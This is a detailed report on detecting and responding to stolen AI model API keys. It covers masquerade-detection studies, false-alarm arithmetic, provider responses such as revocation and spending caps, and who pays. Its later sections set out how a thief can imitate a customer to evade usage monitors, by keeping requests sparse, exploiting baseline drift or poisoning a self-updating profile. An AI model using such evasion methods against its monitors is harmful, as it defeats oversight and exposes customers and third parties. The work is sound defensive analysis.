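In the best-known experiment on recognising a change of user, Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (*Computer Intrusion*, 2001) recorded the commands that about 70 people typed on computers running the Unix operating system. They kept each person's first 15,000 commands, which some people produced in a few days and others over a few months.

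The researchers chose 50 people at random as victims and used the other 20 as masqueraders, or impostors. They divided each victim's commands into blocks of 100 and left the first 50 blocks untouched so that each method could learn the victim's habits. They inserted masqueraders' blocks at random into the remaining 100 blocks. After each honest block, there was a 1% chance that a masquerader would appear, and a masquerader then had an 80% chance of staying for each next block. The people testing the methods did not know where the insertions were. The 40 incidents made up just under 5% of the test data, and 21 of the 50 victims had none.

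One of the six methods looked for commands that the victim had never used and few other users did. Another used Bayes' rule to test whether each command followed the last in the victim's usual way. The six methods missed 31% to 66% of the masqueraders' blocks and raised false alarms on 1.4% to 6.7% of honest ones. The researchers aimed for a 1% false alarm rate with four of the methods, but all four exceeded it. A provider that sets a threshold on past traffic should therefore expect more false alarms than it planned for.

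Maxion and Townsend (2002), in *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*, tried a simpler method on the same data. They ignored the order of the commands in each block and checked whether the mix was more typical of the victim or of everyone else, much as email filters recognise spam. The method caught 61.5% of the masqueraders' blocks with a false alarm rate of 1.3%.

The table compares this with three of the earlier methods. The precision figures are calculated from the published rates. The last column shows the precision if only one block in 10,000 came from an impostor, the same base rate as for the invented provider's keys.

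| Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision in the experiment | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count method of Maxion and Townsend | 61.5% | 1.3% | 70% | 0.5% |
| Rare commands | 39.4% | 1.4% | 58% | 0.3% |
| Order of commands, with Bayes' rule | 69.3% | 6.7% | 33% | 0.1% |
| File compression (a stranger's commands should compress less well alongside the victim's) | 34.2% | 5.0% | 25% | 0.07% |

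Maxion and Townsend concluded that even their improved results were not good enough for real use. They wanted a false alarm rate of at most 1%, and probably far lower, since a system that checks a million events a day would still raise 10,000 false alarms at 1%.

Maxion and Townsend also examined who the errors affected. The original experiment had given different victims different impostors, so nobody could tell whether an impostor was missed because the impostor was skilful or because the victim was easy to imitate. They therefore ran a second test in which each of the 50 people played the impostor against all the others.

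Four people caused 60% of the false alarms, mostly because their habits had changed since the detector learned them. One person was impossible to imitate because three commands made up 99.6% of that person's training data. For the person who was easiest to imitate, the detector accepted 60% of impostors' blocks as genuine. The easiest people to imitate had habits close to the group's average.

This part of the experiment probably applies best to model traffic. A booking assistant resembles the person with three commands, and a general-purpose chatbot resembles the average user. Customers whose work changes often would probably cause many of the false alarms, as the four people did.

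The error rates apply less well to AI model keys, and in some ways they are too pessimistic. For privacy, the researchers recorded only command names, so the detectors had no information about which files or machines the commands affected. A provider can often read the whole request. The masqueraders were also ordinary coworkers doing their normal work, which Schonlau and colleagues considered a worst case. Someone using a dental chain's key to hack a hotel would be much easier to notice, but a programmer using another programmer's key might not be.

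In other ways the experiment was easier than a provider's task. Each block of 100 came entirely from one person, but a thief's requests arrive mixed with the customer's. The false alarm rates are also per block. The dental chain's assistant, handling 400 requests an hour around the clock, would fill 96 blocks a day, so a 1.3% rate would produce more than one false alarm a day on that key alone.

Waiting for more evidence helped only up to a point. With the false alarm rate fixed at 1%, the methods of Schonlau and colleagues caught 15 to 30% of intrusions within the first block. After about ten blocks, all but the weakest had caught 40 to 50%. False alarms often came in long runs, so a customer who had one was likely to have several more.

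### Newer measurements

More recent work has not solved the problem of false alarms in login records. In *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026) tested a detector designed at the bank Wells Fargo. They used the Los Alamos login records that Canale used, which include an authorised team's attacks. The detector compared each person's logins on a given day with their logins over the previous two weeks and with those of similar people. The test covered 13,102 days of individual users' activity, and the attackers were active on 60 of them.

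The detector raised 9.5 alarms a day, and 95.4% of them were false. It found 11.7% of the attack days. When limited to ten alarms a day, a version that used only simple counts, such as the number of logins and failures, found 18% of the attack days, compared with 12% for the full version under the same limit.

Even the 4.6% precision is higher than it would be in practice. The researchers kept every account the attackers had used but only a tenth of the others, to make the data manageable. If the accounts they left out had caused false alarms at the same rate, precision would have been around 0.5%.

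The same researchers also planted artificial attacks in the records. The detector's score separated noisy attacks, such as rapid password guessing, from normal days almost perfectly. Attackers who made a few quiet logins at night were much harder to separate from honest users. These results are most relevant to customers with zero data retention, if the provider has only metadata for them.

High precision in a published test often reflects how common attacks are in the test data. *Trackly* (2026) describes a system that looks for unusual account activity, such as a login from a new country. In a test on artificial data with 2,000 planted anomalies, 97.7% of its alarms were correct (its precision), and it wrongly flagged 2.25% of normal activity (its false positive rate). If only 1 in 10,000 events were anomalous, the same error rates would mean that about 0.4% of its alarms were correct.

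The 45 errors behind the 2.25% figure look like missed attacks rather than false alarms. For every type of anomaly in the test, the number of "false positives" exactly equals the number of planted anomalies that the system failed to detect. The test may therefore provide very little evidence about how often the system flags honest users.

Online games have a problem closer to key theft, because a stranger may play on someone else's account. *You Are Not My Teammate* (2026) compared each account's last five matches with the 20 before them. Its detector caught eight of ten accounts with planted changes of behaviour, at a threshold that also flagged 15 of 100 other accounts. Some of those 15 may have been used by someone else, but if only a few were, the false alarm rate was above 10%. At that rate, a model provider with a million keys would get more than 100,000 false alarms each time it checked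 them all.

Combining unusual behaviour with a judgement of how dangerous it is seems to help. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a search for customers who were misusing a security product. The search combined an automatic anomaly score with experts' risk ratings, and found abuse ten times more effectively. A provider would do something similar by combining a baseline profile with a misuse classifier. But a tenfold improvement could mean that precision, the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.5% to 5% or from 5% to 50%, and only the second would make the alarms manageable.

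The experiment by Liu and colleagues is the closest to model traffic, although it studied attempts to copy a model rather than stolen keys. Suppose the invented provider tested one batch of queries per key per day, and a tenth of the queries on each stolen key came from the thief. At the error rates Liu and colleagues measured, the provider would get about 94 true alarms and 3,000 false ones, a precision of 3%.

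Smaller batches would give an earlier warning, but the method caught far fewer attacks with them. In tests on five of the fourteen data pairings, when a tenth of a batch's queries were attack queries, it caught 93.6% of 1,500-query batches but only 4.8% of 100-query batches.

Liu and colleagues also tested what happens if the "normal" data already contains attacks. When attack queries made up 5% of the baseline, the false alarm rate on clean traffic rose from 1.1% to 62.7%, because clean traffic was now unusual compared with the baseline. Similarly, if a customer's key was stolen before the provider built the profile, the alarm might go off when the thief stopped using it.

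### The evaluation that is missing

To find out how many alarms would be false, a provider would need to test its detector on its own customers' real usage histories. These should cover many months and include product launches, holidays and staff changes, which cause many false alarms. Customers would have to agree, and those with strict privacy rules could run the test in their own cloud storage and return only the error counts. Those who agree might not be typical, so the provider should compare their size and type of work with those of its other customers.

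The provider would then insert recorded attacks into copies of these histories. The attacks should vary in size, for example 10, 100 and 1,000 requests a day, to find the smallest theft the detector can catch. Every customer should get the same attacks, as in the second test by Maxion and Townsend. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a failure came from the attack or from the customer. The set should also include attacks by thieves who want homework help or cheap access for resale, since testing only on hacking would make the misuse classifier look better than it is.

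The people who design a detector should not also create the attacks used to test it. Ghantasala and colleagues acknowledged that one of their own tests had this weakness, because the same program generated the artificial attacks and set the form of the rules for classifying them. They recommend that whoever writes such rules see only data from the training period, and that researchers compare methods at the same number of alarms per day. That number should depend on the provider's size. When Canale made the simulated company ten times as large, the share of attacks found within ten false alarms a day fell by half.

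Real usage histories may contain thefts that nobody noticed, and a detector that found one would seem to have raised a false alarm. The provider should ask customers about a sample of the apparent false alarms before counting them. It should also check some keys that raised no alarm, to confirm that the data it assumes is free of theft mostly is.

The results should give separate error rates for each type of customer, because some types may get far more false alarms than the average suggests. Suppose the invented provider's million customers include 10,000 security firms. If the detector flags 5% of these firms each day and 0.05% of everyone else, the average is still about 0.1%. But half of the false alarms fall on 1% of the customers, and each security firm gets one about every 20 days.

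| Type of customer (invented) | Keys | False alarm rate per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security firms | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 0.05% | 495 |
| All customers | 1,000,000 | About 0.1% | 995 |

Measuring a very low false-alarm rate takes a lot of honest traffic. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent trials, the provider can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate for security firms is below 0.01% a day, the provider would need about 30,000 days of usage, added up across firms, without a single false alarm. That could be 1,000 firms for a month. It would probably need more, because one firm's false alarms come in runs, so its days are not independent trials. Adding more firms would therefore be more useful than following the same ones for longer.

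## What should a provider do when the alarm sounds?

Many alarms will be false, so a provider needs some responses mild enough to use on honest customers. It can start with one of these, see how the customer reacts, and keep severe responses for stronger evidence. How strong the evidence must be depends on how much harm a response would do if the alarm were false and how much it would prevent if the key were stolen.

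### From a message to a suspension

| Response | What it stops | Cost to an innocent customer |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the customer | Nothing, until someone reads the message and acts | A few minutes of someone's time |
| Slow the traffic to the customer's usual volume | Resale and huge bills, but not an attacker who sends few requests | Delays on unusually busy days, such as a product launch |
| Demand fresh proof of identity from the account's owner | A thief who has only the key | Someone has to respond, perhaps at night, and the service is down until then if the provider blocks requests |
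| Withdraw the most capable models | The most dangerous help with hacking, though weaker models still answer | Worse answers, or errors in a program built for one model |
| Revoke the key | All use of that key | An outage until the customer installs a new key |
| Suspend the organisation | All use of the account, including through keys the thief has created | An outage in every product that uses the provider's models |

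A warning message alone often does little to limit the loss. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua quotes a Google Cloud customer who said that Google detected $975 of fraud on a stolen key, sent one email at 11 p.m., and let the bill grow to $18,596. In the forum post *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, the owner of a small Brazilian tyre shop said that an automatic warning arrived two hours after the attack and the billing data arrived after ten hours. Both accounts come from customers in dispute with Google, but the delays are plausible.

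Amazon does more than warn the customer but stops short of revoking the credential. When AWS finds a customer's credential in public, it automatically attaches a quarantine policy to it, opens a support case and notifies the customer. The policy stops anyone who holds the credential from starting new machines, creating new keys or running models on Bedrock, among many other things. The credential still works for some purposes, because AWS wants to avoid shutting down the customer's systems. The quarantine may be a minor nuisance for a company that runs a website on AWS, but it is almost as bad as revocation for a company whose program uses that credential to call a Bedrock model.

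Revocation does less damage if the provider can undo it. Anthropic lets customers disable a key and later re-enable it, or delete it permanently. A provider acting on a suspicion should likewise disable the key rather than delete it. Short-term keys can be more awkward to cancel. On Bedrock, a customer has to end the login session that created the key, as AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys* explains. The policy AWS suggests for this blocks everything the same identity does with credentials issued before a chosen time, so it may interrupt unrelated work.

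Restrictions can also outlast the theft. In *Account blocked from generating standard API keys (AIza...) after leaked key incident*, a developer who had deleted a leaked key reported that they still could not create standard keys or new projects on the day testers were due to try the app. Google was replacing standard keys for everyone that year, so the leak may explain only part of this. A provider that restricts an account should tell the customer how and when the restriction will end.

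### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that a thief is using the key. C is the cost of acting against an honest customer, and H is the harm that acting would avert if the theft is real. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and waiting has an expected cost of p × H. The provider should therefore act when:

p > C / (C + H)

If wrongly revoking a key costs $20,000 and stopping a real theft averts $300,000 of harm, the threshold is 20,000 / 320,000, or 6.25%. (These values are invented, as are the others in this calculation.)

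About 8% of the alarms at the invented provider with a million keys were true, so that provider could justify revoking every key it flagged. Each day, this would avert $27 million in losses (90 × $300,000) and cost honest customers about $20 million (1,000 × $20,000). But a thousand customers a day would lose their service without having done anything wrong, and many would move to another provider.

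A cheaper first step is justified at a much lower probability of theft. For example, the provider could limit the key to its usual volume and ask the owner to confirm the new traffic. If this costs an innocent customer $200 and averts $50,000 of the harm from a real theft, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of theft exceeds 0.4%.

The owner's reply, or lack of one, changes the probability of theft. Suppose it starts at 1% and that, within an hour, owners confirm the traffic in 90% of false alarms but only 5% of thefts (when a careless employee approves it, for example). If the owner confirms, the probability falls to about 0.06%. If an hour passes without confirmation, it rises to about 9%. Revoking the key would now avert the remaining $250,000, which puts the threshold for revocation at 7.4%. The provider should therefore revoke the key, though it would have been wrong to do so an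 hour earlier, when the probability was only 1%.

The formula is only as accurate as the costs that go into it, and costs that fall on other people are the easiest to leave out. If the $300,000 covers only the charges on the account, and the thief would also do $700,000 of damage to a hotel chain, the threshold for immediate revocation drops from 6.25% to 2%. Lost trust raises the threshold. If each wrongful revocation costs $60,000 once the provider counts the customers who leave, the threshold goes from 6.25% to about 17%.

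### Automatic action and human review

Human reviewers can be too slow. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide for organisations that expect attacks, cites one security firm's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they broke into. Another firm found that the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes. The invented provider would also need 34 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, because checking its 1,090 daily alarms at 15 minutes each would take about 270 hours.

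The FBI therefore recommends that organisations automatically revoke compromised credentials and isolate affected systems, then have staff review the activity. Its advice is for organisations under attack, but the argument applies to model providers too. A provider may save the victim's data by cutting off an attacker's agent halfway through a break-in, but probably not if it waits until morning. Speed matters less when a thief runs up charges steadily for three weeks, as METR's did.

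The main objection to automatic action is that it can cut off people who depend on the service. A hospital might use a model to summarise patients' records for emergency staff. If wrongly cutting it off would do $5 million of harm, the threshold for revocation rises from 6.25% to about 94%. A provider that used the same threshold for every customer would be far too quick to cut the hospital off. The provider may not know that a hospital depends on the key, especially if the key belongs to a company that sells the hospital its software.

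In its guide, the FBI acknowledges that automatic actions can interrupt legitimate work and advises organisations to start with narrow, reversible ones, name someone who can undo them, and set a time to review each. The person with authority over an essential service should keep control of any action that could interrupt it, write down the conditions for a shutdown in advance, and name a deputy. In *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response*, Mboizi (2026) also describes deciding who can approve such interruptions as a central part of the FBI's campaign.

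A model provider could adopt a similar arrangement. When customers sign up, it could ask whether anyone's safety depends on the service and get a phone number that someone answers at night. With customers who say yes, it could agree on a restricted mode, which, according to the guide, is safer than a full stop for some industrial and safety systems. The provider could use the hospital's baseline profile to decide which requests to let through. It could keep answering those that carry the hospital's usual instructions and come from its usual addresses, and hold the rest until a person had reviewed them.

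Blocking only the off-profile requests would suit many ordinary customers too. The dental chain's patients could keep booking appointments while the provider refused the hacking requests. Automatic revocation would also let anyone with a stolen key shut down the customer's service on purpose by setting off the alarm, and selective blocking limits that danger.

### Making a stolen key less useful

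Customers can make many stolen keys useless with an allowlist, which blocks requests from any IP address not on it. But a company has to list every address its programs might use. OpenAI tells customers to check the addresses of their disaster-recovery systems before turning on an allowlist. A company that left those out could lose its AI services during an emergency.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen copy works. The access tokens that Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes last between one minute and 24 hours, with a default of one hour. An hour is still long enough to do damage, since Jet Night's victim received more than 60,000 requests an hour. If a customer switches to these tokens but leaves an old API key in the program's settings, Anthropic's software uses the old key without warning, so the customer may wrongly believe it has stopped using long-lived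 keys.

A third approach requires the sender to prove it has something besides the API key. Over an ordinary encrypted connection, only the server has to prove its identity. With mutual TLS, the program connecting to the server also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* explains that once a customer turns this on, OpenAI rejects requests that have a valid API key but no accepted certificate. But OpenAI doesn't check lists of cancelled certificates, so if a thief copies the certificate and its private key, the customer has to change its own settings to shut the thief out and may also have to replace other programs' certificates.

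DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession) is a standard that ties an access token to one private key. The program using the token signs a new proof for every request, and the server rejects the token if the proof comes from a different key. OpenAI can also issue a token lasting at most an hour in exchange for a certificate, but according to OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates (beta)*, this token doesn't use DPoP and isn't cryptographically tied to the certificate. Someone who copied the token could use it with any other certificate that the customer's settings accept.

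These methods bind a key to a machine only if the private key can't leave the machine, for instance because a security chip holds it. Malware can copy a private key stored in an ordinary file as easily as it copies an API key.

Narrow permissions help most when the customer doesn't need the key to call a model. Since 19 June 2026, Google's Gemini API has rejected keys that the customer has not restricted to particular services. Truffle Security, a company that looks for leaked secrets, says thieves could previously take a key from a public web page and use it to run Gemini. It says Google also planned to replace standard keys with a type that works only with Gemini by default and includes faster action against leaks. Permissions help less when the customer needs the key for model calls, because a thief who steals the dental assistant's key can ask about exploits with the same permission the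 assistant uses to answer patients.

Spending caps limit the bill, but they don't act at once:

- OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes a hard monthly limit for a project or a whole organisation. Requests fail once recorded spending reaches it, which can take down a live product, and the final bill may be slightly over the limit.
- Google's caps for Gemini projects take about ten minutes to work, and customers pay for whatever happens in that time, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. One customer quoted by dev.ua reported a $1,800 charge on a $100 limit.
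- Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says that after a customer lifts a cap, it won't trigger again that month unless the customer raises the amount. An owner who lifts the cap to restore service, before cancelling the stolen key, therefore has no cap left.

A provider's default settings can also harm the customer. In *Google reimburses Register sources who were victims of API fraud* (2026), the Australian developer Isuru Fonseka says his bill reached $17,000 within minutes of a hacker taking over his account. Google had automatically moved him from a $250 spending tier to a higher one. Automatic increases are convenient for growing businesses, but a provider could easily ask the customer to confirm one this large and sudden.

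### Thieves inside the customer's own systems

None of these controls does much against a thief working from the customer's own machines. The requests come from an approved address and carry a valid certificate. When a token expires, the customer's program fetches another one, which the thief can use too. Every request stays within the customer's permissions, and a careful thief can keep the spending below the cap. The provider then has to rely on the requests themselves looking unusual.

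METR's attacker got the key by asking an agent for it. Mutual TLS would have made the copied key useless elsewhere, but an attacker who can instruct an agent may not need to copy the key, since the agent can send the requests itself.

Revoking the key also works badly in these cases, because the customer will install the replacement on the same compromised machine. The provider has to tell the customer that the problem is probably inside its network and keep the account restricted until the customer has dealt with it. The FBI's guide warns that blocking new logins may leave existing sessions open, and advises organisations to check service accounts and API tokens as well as people's accounts. It suggests testing this beforehand with a practice account.

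A thief who has stolen an administrator's login can change the account's settings and perhaps answer the provider's security questions. The provider should therefore ask the customer for confirmation through a channel that the account's settings can't change, such as a telephone number on the contract.

### Evidence and warnings

The provider should save the suspicious requests, their times and addresses, and any recent changes to the account before they are deleted. The FBI's guide recommends keeping login and administrative records for at least 90 days, whereas prompt logs are usually kept for 30. AWS's quarantine policy also protects some evidence by stopping anyone who uses the credential from deleting stored files or the keys that encrypt them. The provider should ask customers with zero data retention to save their own copies of the text.

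The provider may also be the first to know that someone else is under attack. If it sees a hotel chain's passwords in an agent's traffic and warns the chain, the chain could change them within minutes. The attacker may already have taken the data if the provider finishes investigating its own customer before sending the warning.

If the "thief" is really a security firm doing authorised work, warning the target could reveal the test to people who were not supposed to know about it. The provider can reduce this risk by describing the activity without naming the customer. It can also go through the authorities. Constantin (2026), in *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*, reports that the FBI asks for early reports so that it can warn other organisations. A single report may protect many of them, since the FBI's guide mentions attackers who went through one supplier to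 try to log in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

Other model providers need to know as well. The group GTG-50020 took one company's keys for several providers, so a provider that revoked its own key and told nobody would have left the other keys in use. The stolen keys are probably the most useful information to share, and they sometimes appear in an attacker's traffic. Each provider can look up a reported key and cancel it without any statistical analysis. Internet addresses are less reliable because they can pass to different users.

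Unit 42 shared its findings on stolen AI keys with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange such information. Legal risk may discourage some companies from doing the same. A 2015 US law protects companies that share signs of an attack with the federal government. When the FBI recorded an episode of its podcast *Ahead of the Threat*, that law was due to expire on 30 January 2026 and the host did not know whether it would, so a provider would have to check what protection it has now.

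### Who pays the bill

The customer usually pays for the stolen usage, at least at first. Unit 42 says that victims have very little recourse to recover the money, and that the cost could bankrupt a small business. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes a software firm in that position. The firm normally spent $180 a month on Gemini, and a thief ran up more than 450 times that in 48 hours.

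Refunds seem inconsistent. Google reversed Fonseka's charges after The Register, a technology news site, wrote about them. He said he had been getting "the runaround" until then. An American engineer with a $5,000 bill got part of it back. In *[CRITICAL-BUG] Massive Overbilling by Gemini API ($9,337.48)*, a developer says Google refused a refund even though its staff had flagged the account as hijacked. Customers who get their money back quickly have little reason to post about it, so these cases don't show how often Google refuses. Anthropic gave refunds after Claude sessions were hijacked, but those covered individuals' logins, not business API keys.

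A provider can reasonably argue that the customer should pay for the early part of a theft, because the customer chose where to keep the key and whether to set a cap, and a provider that refunded everything would attract false claims. That argument is much weaker once the provider has noticed the theft. In the case dev.ua quotes, about $17,600 of the $18,596 in charges came after Google had detected the fraud. By then Google knew more than the customer, who may have been asleep, and could easily have stopped the charges.

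It would be better to make the provider pay for all usage after the point where a reasonable detector would have raised an alarm, such as when a customer who spends $180 a month reaches $1,000 in a day. Making the provider pay only for usage after its own alarm would be simpler, but it would give the provider a reason to raise fewer alarms.

Who pays also affects how soon a provider acts. If the customer owes the whole bill, a provider that considers only its own losses will set H close to zero, and under the formula it will wait until it is almost certain the key is stolen. If the provider had to absorb $100,000 of the charges and a wrongful revocation still cost $20,000, its threshold would fall to about 17%.

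## How well does detection hold against a thief who imitates the customer?

A careful thief will try to avoid setting off an alarm by making malicious traffic resemble the customer's normal traffic, a technique called mimicry. Wagner and Soto showed in 2002 that an attacker who knows what an intrusion detector treats as normal can sometimes disguise an attack as ordinary program behaviour. A thief with a stolen API key can try the same thing, but this slows the work severely if the customer has narrow habits, and hardly at all if the customer's own work looks like hacking.

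No model provider is known to have published a test of whether detection works when a thief with a stolen key imitates the customer. The evidence comes from theory, experiments on related problems, and campaigns that Anthropic caught.

### Four thieves

Thieves who ignore the customer's normal usage pattern are the easiest to catch. Resale services usually ignore it, because they make money by sending as many requests as they can.

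A more careful thief keeps the number and timing of requests close to normal, as the thief using the dental chain's key did. A detector that sorts requests by subject would still flag the theft quickly.

A patient thief also keeps the hacking requests rare, perhaps one or two an hour among hundreds of bookings.

The last thief hardly needs to hide, because the stolen key belongs to a customer who does similar work, such as a penetration-testing firm.

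Anthropic says that attackers gain three things from stolen AI credentials: something to sell, computing power at someone else's expense, and cover, since the records point to the key's owner. Imitating the customer matters most to attackers who want cover. A reseller who expects to lose each key within days has little reason to take the time to do it.

### What patience costs

Let ε be the thief's share of all the requests on the key, and p the share of honest requests that are off-profile, which is 0.5% for the dental assistant. (The dental chain and the other customers in the calculations are invented, as before.) If all the thief's requests are off-profile, the off-profile share rises from p to p + ε(1 − p). Putting this into the formula for D, the average evidence that each request provides, gives an approximation for small ε:

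D ≈ ε² × (1 − p) / (2p)

The average evidence is proportional to ε² because two factors are each proportional to ε. When the thief sends very little, an off-profile request is still almost certainly honest, so it adds to the score only in proportion to ε. The number of extra requests from the thief, which raise the average score above its level for honest traffic, is also proportional to ε.

If the thief sends a share ε of the requests, the delay before an alarm is inversely proportional to D, so it grows as 1/ε² as ε shrinks. The number of requests the thief gets through during that delay therefore grows as 1/ε.

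| Thief's requests per hour, out of 400 | Off-profile share on the key | Average time to the alarm | Thief's requests before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10% | 10 minutes | 6 |
| 2 | 1% | 18 hours | 36 |
| 1 | 0.75% | 63 hours | 64 |
| One every two hours | 0.625% | 10 days | 119 |

The approximation is poor for the first row, where the thief's share is large. A thief who slows from 38 requests an hour to two cuts the rate nineteenfold but gets only six times as many requests through.

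The approximation also fails for extremely slow thieves. Once the calculated delay approaches the average gap between false alarms, here a million requests, an alarm is hardly evidence of a thief.

In the batch tests by Liu and colleagues, detection also fell as the attacker's share of the queries shrank.

### The square-root law

Engineers who study hidden radio signals have found the same trade-off. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) describes a sender, a receiver, and a warden who listens through noise and tries to tell whether anyone is transmitting. The warden can raise a false alarm or miss a transmission. If the warden learns nothing and guesses, the probabilities of these two errors add to 1.

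Bash and colleagues proved that over n uses of the channel, the sender can transmit a number of bits proportional to √n while keeping that sum as close to 1 as desired. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, then as n increases, either the warden becomes almost certain to notice or the receiver can't reliably decode the message.

The law follows from D being proportional to ε². The total evidence after n requests is n × D, which is therefore proportional to nε². To keep that total from growing, the thief must reduce ε in proportion to 1/√n. The number of malicious requests, nε, then grows only as √n, so a theft that lasts four times as long yields only twice as many malicious requests.

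For the dental assistant, a thief could send about four requests in a week, or about seven in four weeks, and keep the sum of the provider's two error probabilities at 0.9 or more. These numbers are far lower than the 36 and 119 in the table because they describe a thief who is almost undetectable. The thieves in the table leave steadily growing evidence, but they can send more requests because the provider has set a high threshold to avoid false alarms.

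The law rests on several assumptions, and a stolen key fits some of them better than others:

- The warden hears noise. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) notes that hidden communication is impossible if the warden's channel has none. A nightly script that only ever sends one kind of request is close to that case, since a single foreign request would stand out.
- The noise in the original proof is Gaussian, or bell-shaped. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (2015) extends the law to a broad class of channels that carry separate symbols, which are more like requests sorted into categories.
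- The sender and receiver normally share a secret, according to *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019). A thief doesn't need one, because the provider answers each request directly and nobody has to pick a message out of the noise.
- The warden only listens. A provider can do more, such as asking the customer whether the strange requests are theirs.
- The warden knows exactly what the noise is like. A provider has only an estimate of the customer's normal traffic, and that traffic changes.

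The last difference helps the thief most. Suppose the dental assistant's off-profile share drifts by a tenth of a percentage point from month to month for legitimate reasons. If a thief adds that much, about 0.4 requests an hour, the provider can't distinguish the theft from the drift by counting, however long it waits. The thief's total therefore grows in proportion to time rather than its square root, reaching about 290 requests in 30 days and 580 in 60.

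*Low Probability of Detection Communication* mentions another exception, in which the sender hides a message in the timing of items in a queue and the amount of hidden information also grows in proportion to time. The square-root law is therefore a good guide to how far imitating the customer limits a thief when the baseline is stable and well measured, but it doesn't guarantee that the thief will get little done.

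### Customers who are easy to imitate

The same thief is harder to detect on the key of a customer who often sends similar requests, because p is in the denominator of the formula. In each row of this table, the thief sends 4 of the 400 requests made each hour.

| Customer | Share of honest requests that resemble the thief's | Average time to the alarm | Thief's requests before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
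| Booking assistant | 0.5% | 5 hours | About 20 |
| Software company | 5% | 38 hours | About 150 |
| Penetration-testing firm | 20% | 7 days | About 700 |

Even the figure for the testing firm assumes that the thief sends only hacking requests. If the thief's mix of requests matched the firm's, D would be zero and this kind of detector could not distinguish the thief's requests from the firm's.

A thief is also harder to detect when the customer has more traffic. Suppose a coding platform has the same habits as the software company but a hundred times the traffic. A thief who still sends four requests an hour now accounts for a hundredth of the previous share of traffic, so the alarm takes about ten thousand times as many requests to go off. Those requests arrive a hundred times as fast, so the delay in hours grows about a hundredfold. Detection would be harder still on a real coding platform,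 because its users keep starting new projects, which keeps changing its baseline.

### What works against the thief

To imitate a customer, a thief needs to know how that customer normally behaves, which the key alone doesn't reveal. Someone who finds a key in a public container may be able to guess the customer's line of business, but not that its traffic drops at lunchtime or that 0.5% of its requests are off-profile. Bash and colleagues found a similar handicap in radio, where a sender who doesn't know how much noise the warden hears has to transmit less than the square-root law would otherwise allow.

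A provider shouldn't rely on the thief not knowing the customer's normal pattern. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, argue that designers should assume the attacker knows both how the detector works and what it has learned, since anyone who can watch the same application can collect much the same normal traffic. A thief inside the customer's network may be able to read logs of everything the customer has sent.

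Keeping to a customer's normal request rate can also slow the thief down. In one break-in that Anthropic investigated, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud in about three hours. In another, they began copying data in bulk within hours of getting in. An attacker limited to one request an hour would have received only about three answers from the model in the time the first break-in took. If an exploit takes 50 rounds of trial and error, a thief sending one request every two hours needs more than four days to finish it. By then the victim may have fixed the vulnerability or changed the stolen password, and the key's owner may have replaced the key.

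The third advantage is that the hacking has to appear in the traffic in some form. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that an agent working through a task split into parts typically does something harmful, such as accessing credentials, several requests before the one that completes the attack. A monitor that detects this step can respond before the whole plan is clear.

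A misuse classifier can therefore catch a patient thief even if it recognises few of the thief's requests. If it flags only 5% of them, the chance that it misses all 36 requests in the earlier example is 0.95 to the power of 36, or about 16%. On a booking assistant's key, where honest requests almost never trigger the classifier, one flag would justify a closer look. But this calculation assumes that the classifier's misses are independent. If the thief has found a wording that the classifier doesn't recognise, it may miss all 36 requests for the same reason.

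### Corrupting a profile that keeps learning

If a profile updates itself, the thief can also change what the provider considers normal. Kloft and Laskov worked out how far an attacker can shift such a profile. Their detector represents each request as a point and calculates the average of past points. It accepts any new point within a fixed distance of that average, called the radius, and updates the average with the points it accepts. The attacker tries to move the average far enough that the detector accepts an attack.

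The result depends on how the detector updates the profile. In the table, n is the number of requests in the original profile, i is the number the attacker adds, and ν is the attacker's share of traffic.

| How the profile learns | How far the attacker can move it, in radii | Effort needed to move it three radii |
|---|---|---|
| It remembers all past requests | At most ln(1 + i/n) | At least 19 times as many requests as the original profile held |
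| It keeps a fixed number of requests, and the attacker controls all new traffic | i/n | Three times as many |
| It keeps a fixed number, and the attacker supplies only a share ν of new traffic | On average, at most ν/(1 − ν) | Impossible unless the attacker sends 75% of the traffic |

A profile that keeps all past data is the hardest to corrupt, but it adapts slowly when the customer's business changes. The third row best matches the case of a stolen key, because the real customer keeps sending requests too. A thief with 10% of the traffic could move the profile by at most 0.11 radii on average, even over years.

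Kloft and Laskov tested their bounds on real web server requests and 20 types of attack. The attacker needed to control about 5% to 15% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one exploit, the theory predicted a minimum of 15.2%, and in simulation the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

They also propose a safeguard based on false alarms, which increase as the profile moves towards the attack because some of the customer's own requests then fall outside it. The provider can hold back new data, for example for a day, measure the false alarm rate, and stop updating the profile if the rate is too high. In their experiment, where the normal rate was 0.1%, a limit of 0.5% worked well.

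These attacks were already close to normal web traffic because the researchers had disguised their most obvious features. Requests for hacking help are probably much further from a dental chain's bookings, so the thief would need a larger share of the traffic. The bounds also apply only if the detector learns solely from requests it has accepted. The simple blending formula described earlier learns from every request, and the dental thief changed its baseline a great deal in three weeks.

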